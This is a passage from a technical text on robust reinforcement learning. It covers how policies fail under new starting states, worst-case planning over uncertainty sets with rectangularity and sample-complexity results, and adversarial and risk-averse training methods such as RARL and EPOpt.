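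### Earlier evidence from throwing and a maze game

Two studies from 2018 had already found that policies can fail from starts close to those they were trained on. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, using PPO, another widely used algorithm. Each random seed fixed one starting state, including the position of the box. They varied the number of training seeds, then tested on 100 other seeds and multiplied the initial state by a factor $m$ to widen the range of starts.

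| Training seeds | Return at $m = 1$ | Return at $m = 20$ | Return at $m = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −101.13 | −110.31 |
| 5 | −52.77 | −53.93 | −64.51 |
| 100 | −49.68 | −50.32 | −58.85 |

The number of seeds matters far more than the multiplier. Going from one seed to five raises performance by 48 points, while widening the range of starts a hundredfold lowers it by 9 to 12. The seed effect is intrinsic error, and only the effect of the multiplier is external. This shows that a policy can fail on new starts because it trained on too few starts. Wide starts could still be harmful, because a large multiple of a tiny range may still be small.

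Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by crossing line segments for the first time, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They divided states into three kinds. On-policy states are those the trained policy reaches, off-policy states are those only another policy would reach, and unreachable states are valid positions that no policy can reach from the usual start. For example, the usual opening position with one segment already filled in is unreachable. The filled segment leaves the agent slightly less to do, but in one episode it cut the agent's score by a factor of ten.

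When Witty and colleagues placed the player on a random square, the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without crossing any segments. An agent trained on random squares reached 90% of the original agent's normal score, so the squares were not too hard to play from. However, an agent trained with some enemies removed reached only 14%, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. An agent trained on the changed starts can train badly, and its score is then a poor measure of how hard those starts are.

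The Amidar agent also estimated the value of each state as it played. Its errors were small and centred on zero in the normal game, but it always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states. A developer therefore has to get $V(s)$ for the reweighting formula by running the policy, rather than using the network's estimate.

### Fine-tuning can narrow a policy

The policies above never learned to handle the new starts, but a policy can also lose an ability it had. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies that had learned from expert demonstrations in small grid worlds, using reinforcement learning on 50 fixed layouts. They then moved the start to other rooms, choosing ten positions in each room that the original policy had visited during exploratory runs. Every task remained solvable.

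In a world called Four Rooms, the original policy succeeded in 70.4% of episodes from the usual start and 65.0% from new ones. After fine-tuning with PPO, it succeeded in 89.2% from the usual start but only 15.3% from the new ones. Training had concentrated on one successful route and removed most of the policy's competence elsewhere. Fine-tuning with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, improved both rates, to 89.6% and 82.7%.

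Hamid and colleagues' own method, polychromic PPO, scores episodes in sets of four. A set's score is its average return multiplied by the fraction of its episodes that took different routes, so four copies of the same successful route score zero. The method achieved 92.4% from the usual start and 88.7% from the new starts.

Four Rooms is the most favourable case for polychromic PPO. In the other four worlds, moving the start lowered the success rate by an average of 18 percentage points for PPO and 19 for polychromic PPO. Polychromic PPO still succeeded more often from new starts in all four, but mainly because it also did better from the usual start.

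### Robot arms that begin in a new pose

Much larger policies have the same weakness. Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network trained on images and text from the web and training it further to control a robot. As Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, it typically takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and produces a short sequence of movements. Most such models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. The trained model is still a policy, and its success rate serves as its return.

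*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One alteration shifted the arm's initial joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5 (about 6 to 29 degrees, if the unit is radians). The physics stayed the same, so this changes only $P_0$. The first four rows below are from *LIBERO-Plus*, and the last three are from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a model that learns to predict future video as well as actions.

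| Model | Success from the usual pose (%) | Success from changed poses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 77.5 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 |

Before releasing the benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that most models could solve, so the newer models faced a slightly harder test. OpenVLA-OFT scores 31.9% on the released version, rather than 37.2%. ΔWAM's 96.2% therefore shows that success is possible from nearly all the changed poses, so the earlier models' losses on this benchmark were almost entirely regret.

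The figure for $\pi_0$ needs some caution because *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of $\pi_0$ that scores 40.8% from changed poses. The two versions differ by more than 30 points on new starts, though they score within three points of each other on the usual ones. The lower figure came from a public version of a model whose developers had used about 10,000 hours of robot data, but it is uncertain evidence that a large dataset gives no protection.

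High scores on one benchmark do not mean that the problem is solved. On a set of two-armed tasks in the ΔWAM paper, $\pi_{0.5}$ falls from 78.4% to 27.6% when the starting pose changes. Two other models score almost the same before the change, but LingBot-VA falls from 92.1% to 36.2% and ΔWAM only from 92.2% to 81.4%. Other recent models still have trouble with LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the model ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.75% of standard tasks but 60.77% of those with changed poses. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a changed pose lowers the score of a model trained only on LIBERO by 36.5 points, more than any other kind of change in the benchmark.

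A new pose may reduce success so much because it changes the required movements as well as the image. If the arm begins to the left of a cup instead of to the right, grasping the cup requires motion in the opposite direction. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers this explanation and tests a remedy, in which the model expresses its movements relative to a local frame inferred from its observations. The model's success rate from changed poses is 66.0%, well above the rates of all ten models that Fei and colleagues tested but below those of $\pi_{0.5}$, X-VLA and ΔWAM.

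Fei and colleagues suspect that some models replay memorized trajectories. Their test of object positions supports this. Several models performed well when extra objects appeared on the table but failed much more often when the target object started in a different position.

### Wider starts and their price

The obvious remedy is to train from the starting states that might occur in deployment. Other kinds of variety in the training data are a poor substitute. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations, made by replaying recorded actions in scenes with new lighting, camera angles and other changes. None of the added scenes changed the arm's starting pose. Success under new camera angles rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

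Reda and colleagues found that training from a wider range of starting states slowed learning and lowered the final return for most of the simulated bodies they tested. A Walker2D policy trained and tested at $\kappa = 0.5$ earned 1,793, compared with 2,459 for a policy trained and tested on narrow starts. This gap overstates the return lost by training for robustness, because the wide starts are themselves harder. A fair comparison would test both policies from the narrow starts.

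Witty and colleagues diversified training by having the Amidar agent take 50 random actions at the beginning of each episode. This nearly doubled its score in all the unreachable states they tested and from positions that human players had reached, and the agent also scored higher than the original from the usual start. Random opening actions need no special simulator, but they reach only states near the normal start, and they may end the episode in a game where a wrong step is fatal.

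Training from a wide range of starting states can fail when reward comes only at the goal. Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated arm to slide a ring onto a peg and to turn a key in a lock, with starts spread throughout the area within 40 cm of the goal. The policies succeeded from about 10% of starts with the ring and 2% with the key, all close to the goal. From anywhere else, the arm almost never reached the goal by chance, so it had almost no reward to learn from.

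Their solution, a reverse curriculum, begins at the end of the task:

1. Put the arm in a state where the task is already complete, and take short sequences of random actions to find nearby states.
2. Train the policy from these states for a few iterations.
3. Keep the starts from which it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. Easier ones have little left to teach, and harder ones give almost no reward.
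4. Take random actions from the remaining starts to find new ones slightly further away, mix in some old starts so that the policy does not forget them, and repeat.

Random actions work better here than random changes to the joint angles, which could easily put the arm inside the peg. With this curriculum and the same learning algorithm as before, the policies learned to succeed from many distant starts. When Florensa and colleagues omitted the third step and kept every start, learning was slower but still better than with uniform starts.

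The method needs a simulator that can begin in any chosen state, one example of a completed task, and random actions that can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. The last requirement rules out tasks with irreversible steps. On the slippery ledge, for example, random actions after a fall cannot lead back to the start. The tests on the ring and key also favoured the method somewhat, because Florensa and colleagues generated the test starts by long random walks from the goal, so all of them were reachable that way.

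Restarting from states the policy has already visited does not require a completed example. Florensa and colleagues trace the idea to Sham Kakade and John Langford, who proved in 2002 that training from a well-chosen restart distribution can improve a policy's performance even from its original starts. Restarts plausibly help with new starts too, because spreading training over more states keeps the ratio $P_0'(s)/P_0(s)$ from becoming very large. Polychromic PPO uses such restarts, running eight extra episodes from each of several visited states. It also changes the scoring, so its results in Four Rooms do not show how much the restarts contribute. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in software but slow or impossible with a real robot.

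One option for real robots is to combine real demonstrations with practice from varied starts in simulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares three ways of training $\pi_{0.5}$ to pick up and place objects, using a real arm that starts in poses inside or outside the training range. All three versions performed about equally well from familiar poses. From unfamiliar ones, success fell sharply after training on real demonstrations alone, less sharply when the training included simulated demonstrations, and least when the model also learned by reinforcement in the simulator, where it could make mistakes and practise recovering from them.

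## Planning against the worst transition probabilities in a set

Training from more starting states only requires a simulator that can begin anywhere. Preparing for changed dynamics is harder, because the transition probabilities can change in endlessly many ways. One approach is to define a set of dynamics that deployment might plausibly have and to look for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

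$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; J_P(\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. A problem of this form is called a robust Markov decision process. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Most current research builds on two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

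Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the dynamics in $\mathcal{U}$ that lower the policy's return the most. If the deployment dynamics lie in $\mathcal{U}$, the policy earns at least the value of this game. This guarantee does not limit regret, because a policy that earns 0.8 under all the dynamics in the set may still do much worse than the best policy for the deployment dynamics.

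### The worst-case update

Ordinary planning rests on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation replaces that average with the lowest average the set allows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)\, \in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

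A common choice for $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is a total variation ball, which contains every next-state distribution within a distance $\sigma$ of the nominal one. Suppose that an action earns a reward of 2 and leads to states worth 10, 6 and 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that no state in the environment is worth less than 1, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The average next value is 7.0, so an ordinary update gives the action a value of $2 + 0.9 \times 7.0 = 8.3$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.1 of probability from the best next state to the worst, which changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average drops to 6.1 and the value of the action to 7.49. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the adversary moves all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, which lowers the average to 2.0.

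The minimum looks like an optimization over a whole probability distribution, but it reduces to a search for one number. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

$$\min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') = \max_{\alpha} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} P_{\text{nom}}(s') \min\big(V(s'), \alpha\big) - \sigma\,(\alpha - V_{\min}) \Big\},$$

where $P_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal distribution, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state, and $\alpha$ is a cap on the values. In the example, the best cap is 10 when $\sigma = 0.1$. When $\sigma = 0.6$ it is 6, which gives $5.0 - 0.6 \times 5 = 2.0$, as before.

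Robust value iteration repeats the update for every state until the values converge. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary planning. On the ledge, with $\sigma = 0.09$ around the training value of $p = 0.01$, the worst case at each step is $p = 0.1$, so the short path gets its wet-ledge value of 0.590.

A total variation ball lets the adversary move probability to any state, including one the action could never lead to in the simulator. For example, a robot standing still might be lying on its back one step later. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) or chi-square divergence, two other measures of how much distributions differ, let the adversary reweight only next states that already have some probability. This difference strongly affects how much data robust planning needs.

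### What rectangularity makes possible

The robust Bellman equation minimizes separately for each state-action pair. This is valid only if the adversary's choice of transition probabilities for one pair never restricts its choice for another. A set with this property is $(s,a)$-rectangular. In an $s$-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

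*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows what this dependence changes with an example. A robot repeatedly crosses a corridor, choosing the left or right side each time. A crossing succeeds with unknown probability $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right. Each crossing takes two steps, and each success gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that always succeeded would have a discounted return of 4.74.

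With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary can make both sides fail every time, so no policy is guaranteed any return. If the planner knows that the two probabilities add up to 1, the set is $s$-rectangular, and a robot that flips a coin before each crossing succeeds half the time whatever $p$ is. Its guaranteed return is 2.37, while a robot that always uses the same side is guaranteed no return. The best policy for an $s$-rectangular set may have to randomize, but for an $(s,a)$-rectangular set some deterministic policy is always as good as any other policy.

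Memory can also help when $p$ can only be 0 or 1, because the first crossing reveals which side works. A robot that remembers it is guaranteed 4.29. This advantage disappears if $p$ can also be anything in between, because the adversary can choose $p = 0.5$, and the robot can then learn nothing from earlier crossings. More generally, when an $s$-rectangular set is closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. Grand-Clément also shows that the guarantee for such a policy stays the same if the adversary may change the dynamics at every step. The guarantee therefore covers a floor that becomes slicker halfway through an episode. But planning this way assigns no extra value to a policy that could work out how slippery the floor is and adjust.

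Rectangularity makes these problems tractable because it turns the adversary's task into a Markov decision process. For a fixed policy, the adversary chooses next-state distributions in each state, much as a planner chooses actions, so standard planning methods can find its best choices. Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that planners can also find the best policy efficiently for $s$-rectangular sets. They proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard for arbitrary sets, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist.

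Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard. In a proof that Grand-Clément adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, a traveller moves at random along one-way roads between cities, earning 1 only on each visit to the home city. An adversary picks the probabilities, but those leading into each city must add up to 1, as must those leading out. To minimize the return, the adversary keeps the traveller away from home as long as possible. The average time between visits home is at most the number of cities. The return reaches the lowest value this limit allows only if every round trip takes exactly that long, which requires a route that visits every city once before returning home. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether such a route exists, which is NP-hard to determine. The rule about incoming probabilities makes the set non-rectangular, because the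 choice for one city restricts the choices for the others.

### One policy for every starting state

The initial-state distribution $P_0$ does not appear in the robust Bellman equation. With a closed and convex $s$-rectangular set, one choice of dynamics minimizes a policy's value from all states at once, because the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state separately. The worst-case return is then the average of the worst-case values, weighted by $P_0$, so a policy that maximizes each of these values is optimal for any $P_0$.

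This can fail when the same unknown quantity affects several states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, episodes last one step and a single unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states. In the first state, the best action has an average reward of $1-p$. In the second, the policy can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$.

In this example, the best robust policy depends on where episodes start. If every episode starts in the second state, the robust policy never gambles, because the gamble could lose 1. If half the episodes start in each state, a policy that never gambles is guaranteed nothing, because at $p = 1$ the first state also pays 0. A policy that gambles half the time is guaranteed an average of 0.25, because the first state pays 1 when the gambles lose at $p = 0$, and the gambles win when the first state pays nothing at $p = 1$.

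When the dynamics are known, the best action does not depend on how an episode began, as Florensa and colleagues observed, but this does not hold for every robust problem. With a non-rectangular set, the start distribution $P_0$ helps determine which dynamics are the worst, so a robust policy can stop being optimal when only $P_0$ changes. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, only $s$-rectangular ones guarantee a policy that is best from every start distribution for all possible rewards and discount factors.

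### A ledge with one wet step

Rectangular sets often contain dynamics that nobody expects. Suppose an engineer knows that water drips onto one of the five steps along the ledge, but not which one. That step has $p = 0.1$ and the other four have $p = 0.01$. Wherever the water falls, the short path is worth $0.9 \times 0.99^4 = 0.865$, which is more than the long path's 0.8.

A rectangular set cannot express the constraint that only one step can be wet. Because any step might be wet, the set has to allow for each of them, and its independence condition then allows all five to be wet together. The robust Bellman equation therefore gives the short path a value of 0.590, and the planner takes the long path. Compared with the short path, this loses 0.065 of return in the true worst case and 0.151 if the ledge is dry. The excess caution leads to the wrong choice only because no more than one step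 can be wet. If two could be, the short path's worst-case value would be 0.786, and the long path would be the right choice.

In this small case, the planner can recover the correct answer by including the number of wet steps the adversary has left in the state. With one left, a position's value is the smaller of 0.9 times the next position's value with none left and 0.99 times the next position's value with one left. Working backwards gives 0.865. A real walker could not observe this count, but that does not matter here because the walker makes its only choice before stepping onto the ledge. Shie Mannor and colleagues proposed limits of this kind in 2012 as "lightning does not strike twice". They later extended the idea to k-rectangular sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clement list among those that planners can handle efficiently.

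### Linking states through shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement propose a different way to avoid excess caution. In many applications, they argue, a few underlying factors affect the transitions in many states, so the probabilities should vary together. They write each next-state distribution as a mixture of $r$ factors:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states. If the adversary can choose each factor independently, the set is $r$-rectangular. Such a set can link the transition probabilities of different states and still allow efficient planning, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. In two numerical examples, policies planned with this model had higher returns than policies planned with an $s$-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal dynamics.

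*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses factors for some states and an $s$-rectangular set for the rest.

However, Grand-Clément's 2026 notes show that linking states through factors helps less than it seemed to. When rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, an $r$-rectangular set gives every policy that depends only on the current state the same worst-case return as the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing it. For any given values of the next states, the worst choice of a factor is the one with the lowest average value, and this choice is the same in every state where the factor appears. The adversary can therefore choose the worst transitions in every state at once, even though the states share factors. The improvement in the 2018 examples must have come from limiting the possible transitions in each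 state more tightly, since an $(s,a)$-rectangular set with the same range of transitions at each state and action would have given the same worst-case returns.

This result also rules out a factor model for the drip. Any $r$-rectangular set that contains all five versions of the ledge that have one wet step has a worst case of 0.590 or lower, because the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set that contains it includes the ledge with five wet steps. When rewards do depend on the next state, the efficient methods no longer apply, and computing a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard even with a single factor.

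### How many samples robust planning needs

So far the planner has known the nominal dynamics exactly. In practice it often has to estimate them from samples. Theorists ask how many samples the planner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\eta$ of the best possible from every state. They usually assume it has a simulator of the nominal environment that can sample the next state for any state and action.

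For ordinary planning with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed is of the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \eta^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, as do all the rates below. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$ (out of a maximum return of 100), it gives 400 million.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that robustness can make learning either cheaper or more expensive, depending on how the planner measures distance. For total variation balls of radius $\sigma$, the rate is

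$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\, \eta^2}\, \min\Big\{ \frac{1}{\sigma}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \Big\}.$$

This rate equals the ordinary rate for small $\sigma$ and falls below it once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. At $\sigma = 0.09$, the number of samples falls from 400 million to about 44 million.

For chi-square sets, the number of samples needed is at least the ordinary rate times $1 + \sigma/(1-\gamma)$, so it never falls below the ordinary rate. The ordinary rate times $1 + \max\{\sqrt{\sigma}, \sigma\}/(1-\gamma)$ is enough.

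Total variation makes learning easier because the adversary can always send a fraction $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state. The best and worst states then cannot differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, which is about 10 in this example, compared with 100 in ordinary planning. Values in a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate. This reduction comes from a more pessimistic goal, in which rewards far in the future count for less. Lobel and Parr found the same change in the discount factor, from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, when they studied errors in the dynamics.

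Chi-square sets are more difficult because they can magnify small errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.999 and to a fall worth 0 with probability 0.001, and the samples contain no falls. An ordinary planner overestimates the action's value by 0.001, and so does one that uses a total variation ball. A chi-square set around the estimate contains no falls, because it can only reweight outcomes that have occurred. Around the true distribution, a chi-square set of radius 0.818 allows falls with a probability of almost 0.03, so a planner that uses the estimated set overestimates the action's worst-case value by about 30 times as much as the ordinary planner overestimates its average. Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to the shape of a chi-square set, which depends strongly on its centre, while a total variation ball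 has nearly the same shape everywhere.

Rare transitions also matter for KL sets. The best earlier guarantee required more samples than ordinary planning by a factor of $1/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma))$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, reduce this factor, for a radius $\sigma$ below 1, to

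$$1 + \min\Big\{ e^{\sigma/p_{\min}}, \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_{\min}}, \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For very small sets, the sample bound is close to the ordinary rate. Wang, Bastian and colleagues also prove the first lower bounds that cover every radius. Once the radius $\sigma$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. Planning then requires only knowing which transitions can occur, and about $|S||A|/p_{\min}$ samples are enough for any target accuracy.

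The same radius allows different amounts of change under different distances, so a fair comparison uses sets that are just large enough to contain the same change. The table compares such sets for an increase in the chance of slipping from 0.01 to 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$.

| Distance | Radius needed | Samples compared with ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | One ninth |
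| KL | 0.144 | 17 to 77 times as many |
| Chi-square | 0.818 | 83 to 91 times as many |

These ratios leave out constants and describe the hardest environments, so they only roughly indicate how much data each set requires. Under the earlier guarantee for KL sets, the upper figure in that row would be 10,000. Even so, sets that contain the same wet ledge can differ by a factor of hundreds in the data they require.

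Some tasks have no natural end or discount factor, and the usual goal is then the highest average reward per step. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give sample guarantees for this goal that cover both kinds of rectangularity and four families of sets, including KL and total variation. Earlier guarantees covered only $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and mostly required strong assumptions about how policies move among the states. Lu and colleagues need about

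$$\frac{|S||A|\, H^2}{p_{\min}^2\, \eta^2}$$

samples to learn a good policy, and a factor of $p_{\min}$ fewer to estimate the best worst-case average without finding a policy that achieves it. Here $H$ measures how much total reward a good starting state can add compared with a bad one before the long-run average takes over. It plays roughly the role that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays in discounted problems.

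Their conditions ensure that the best worst-case average is the same from every starting state. KL sets must be small enough to keep all the nominal transitions possible. Total variation sets can have any positive radius, since the adversary can then connect any state to any other.

All of these rates grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are useful only when the planner can list the states in a table. A robot with a camera has too many states to list, so it needs a neural network to approximate the worst-case update, and most of these guarantees no longer hold.

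### Nothing in the theory chooses the set

When the only problem is a shortage of data, the planner can estimate the dynamics from samples and use a confidence region around the estimate as the set $\mathcal{U}$. If the region contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least 95% probability, as Grand-Clément notes. But the region describes only the environment that produced the samples. With unlimited data from a simulator, it shrinks to a single point, and the robust policy becomes the ordinary, non-robust policy.

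For changed dynamics, the size of the set must be chosen another way. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, call it a "design choice". They add worst-case updates to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. Their estimates converge as fast as those of the ordinary method, and their planner handles mismatched dynamics better in two small test problems. But the guarantee for deployment depends on the set being large enough to include the real environment's dynamics.

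A set that is too large can also make the plan too cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, notes that worst-case planning tends to be too conservative because it ignores any information about which dynamics are likely. Averaging over possible dynamics uses that information but requires choosing their probabilities. Planning against the worst of several probability distributions still requires choosing those distributions. Grand-Clément shows that if the dynamics are drawn afresh at each step, and the adversary chooses the distribution for each state separately, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary robust one whose set contains the average dynamics.

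In the ledge example, the radius $\sigma$ alone determines which path the planner takes. With a total variation ball around $p = 0.01$, the planner takes the short path along the ledge if $\sigma$ is below about 0.034 and the long path that avoids it if $\sigma$ is above. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.03 therefore leads to a regret of 0.210 if $p$ turns out to be 0.1, while setting it to 0.04 leads to a regret of 0.151 if the ledge stays dry.

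## Training neural policies against disturbances and adversaries

The worst-case update needs the value of every possible next state, which a planner can look up if the states fit in a table. A simulated robot has continuous states, its simulator usually returns a single next state for each action, and its policy is a neural network, so nobody can compute the exact worst case. Researchers approximate it with something a learner can sample. Some train a second network to disturb the robot, some train on the worst few of many simulated environments, and some use a formula that gives more weight to bad outcomes. These methods protect against different sets of changes, and a method's set is sometimes narrower than its theory implies.

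### A second network that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat a change in dynamics as an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction has the same effect on a robot's foot as a push against its motion. A policy that withstands every push up to some size should therefore cope with many changes in friction and mass, without anyone having to list them.

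Their method, RARL, trains two networks in the same simulator. The protagonist controls the robot's joints. The adversary applies forces of limited size at chosen points on the body, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both networks act, and improve the protagonist for several updates.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed, run new episodes, and improve the adversary for several updates.

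Both networks learn with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy.

The learned forces make physical sense. When a pole being balanced on a cart is already tilting, the adversary pushes it further in the same direction. With a one-legged hopper, the adversary pushes against the motion while the foot is in the air. When the foot lands, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the foot's grip as a slippery floor would.

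The adversary's maximum force corresponds to the size of the uncertainty set. If it is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too large, the protagonist always fails and has nothing to learn from. The adversary can choose a new force in every state, as in a rectangular set, whereas a heavier torso keeps the same weight for the whole episode. RARL can therefore be too cautious, like a planner that prepares for five wet steps when only one can be wet.

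Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. With changed mass and friction, RARL policies generally kept more of their return than policies trained with TRPO alone. RARL also had a higher average return on four of the five tasks when nothing had changed, and about the same return on the fifth. Its best policy was clearly ahead of TRPO's best on two of those four tasks, with a return of 5,444 rather than 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 rather than 5,418 on Walker2D. RARL could not have beaten the TRPO policies in the training environment if they had been optimal for it, so the adversary must have improved learning in general on these tasks. Some of RARL's advantage after a change may therefore have nothing to do with robustness.

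### Two learners that never settle

Alternating training can cycle without converging. In Grand-Clément's corridor, if the robot always crosses on the left, the adversary's best reply is to make the left side fail. The robot then switches to the right, the adversary makes that side fail, and the cycle repeats. The robust policy is to choose a side by coin flip, but neither learner has an incentive to settle there. Keeping the adversary fixed does not solve this, because the protagonist can then overfit to one pattern of pushes.

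*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) proposes starting with an adversary that acts at random. The adversary's objective includes a bonus for randomness, which at first outweighs the rest of the objective. This makes early training easier, because the protagonist can learn the task much as it would without an opponent. As the bonus shrinks, the adversary's pushes become more harmful, until the protagonist faces the same game as in ordinary RARL, against a fully optimizing adversary.

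### Training on the worst fraction of simulators

Another approach needs no second learner. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, draw the simulator's physical parameters at random and train the policy on the draws where it does worst. For a chosen fraction $f$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, J_P(\pi) \;\big|\; J_P(\pi) \le q_f \,\big],$$

where $q_f$ is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction $f$ of the sampled environments. Finance uses the same measure under the name conditional value at risk. With $f = 1$, this is the ordinary average over simulators. As $f$ approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

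Suppose that the slip probability $p$ on the ledge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.08. The long path is always worth 0.8, and the short path is worth 0.820 on average, so a learner that maximizes the average takes the short path. In the worst tenth of cases, where $p$ is between 0.072 and 0.08, the short path is worth 0.674 on average. A learner that maximizes the average over that tenth ($f = 0.1$) therefore takes the long path. This choice lowers the overall average by 0.020 and raises the average in the worst tenth by 0.126.

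The algorithm itself works with episodes:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters and run one episode with each.
2. Find the return that separates the worst fraction $f$ of the episodes from the rest.
3. Update the policy using only the episodes at or below that return.

With $f = 0.1$, each update in the robot experiments uses 24 of the 240 episodes. When outcomes are random, this shortcut doesn't distinguish bad dynamics from bad luck. About 18% of walkers on the ledge fall, so the worst tenth of returns are all zero and the algorithm keeps only episodes that end in a fall. Fewer than a fifth of those falls happen in the slipperiest tenth of environments. The problem is smaller in simulators with little randomness, where a low return mostly reflects the parameters.

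Rajeswaran and colleagues varied a hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values:

| Policy trained on | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All sampled simulators | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| The worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
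| The worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| The worst tenth | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| The worst twentieth | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes simply from varying the simulator. Compared with training on everything, training on the worst tenth lowers the mean by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile. Training on the worst twentieth looks too conservative, because it lowers the mean by another 174 and raises the 5th percentile by only 44. The pattern is not entirely smooth, since training on the worst half gives lower 5th and 10th percentiles than training on everything.

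Training on only a small, worst-performing fraction of episodes is also unstable, because a policy that learns only from its failures has few successes to build on, especially at the beginning. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 updates and on the worst fraction for the next 100.

### Robustness from randomness

Some ordinary algorithms give a degree of robustness without simulating any disturbance. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward:

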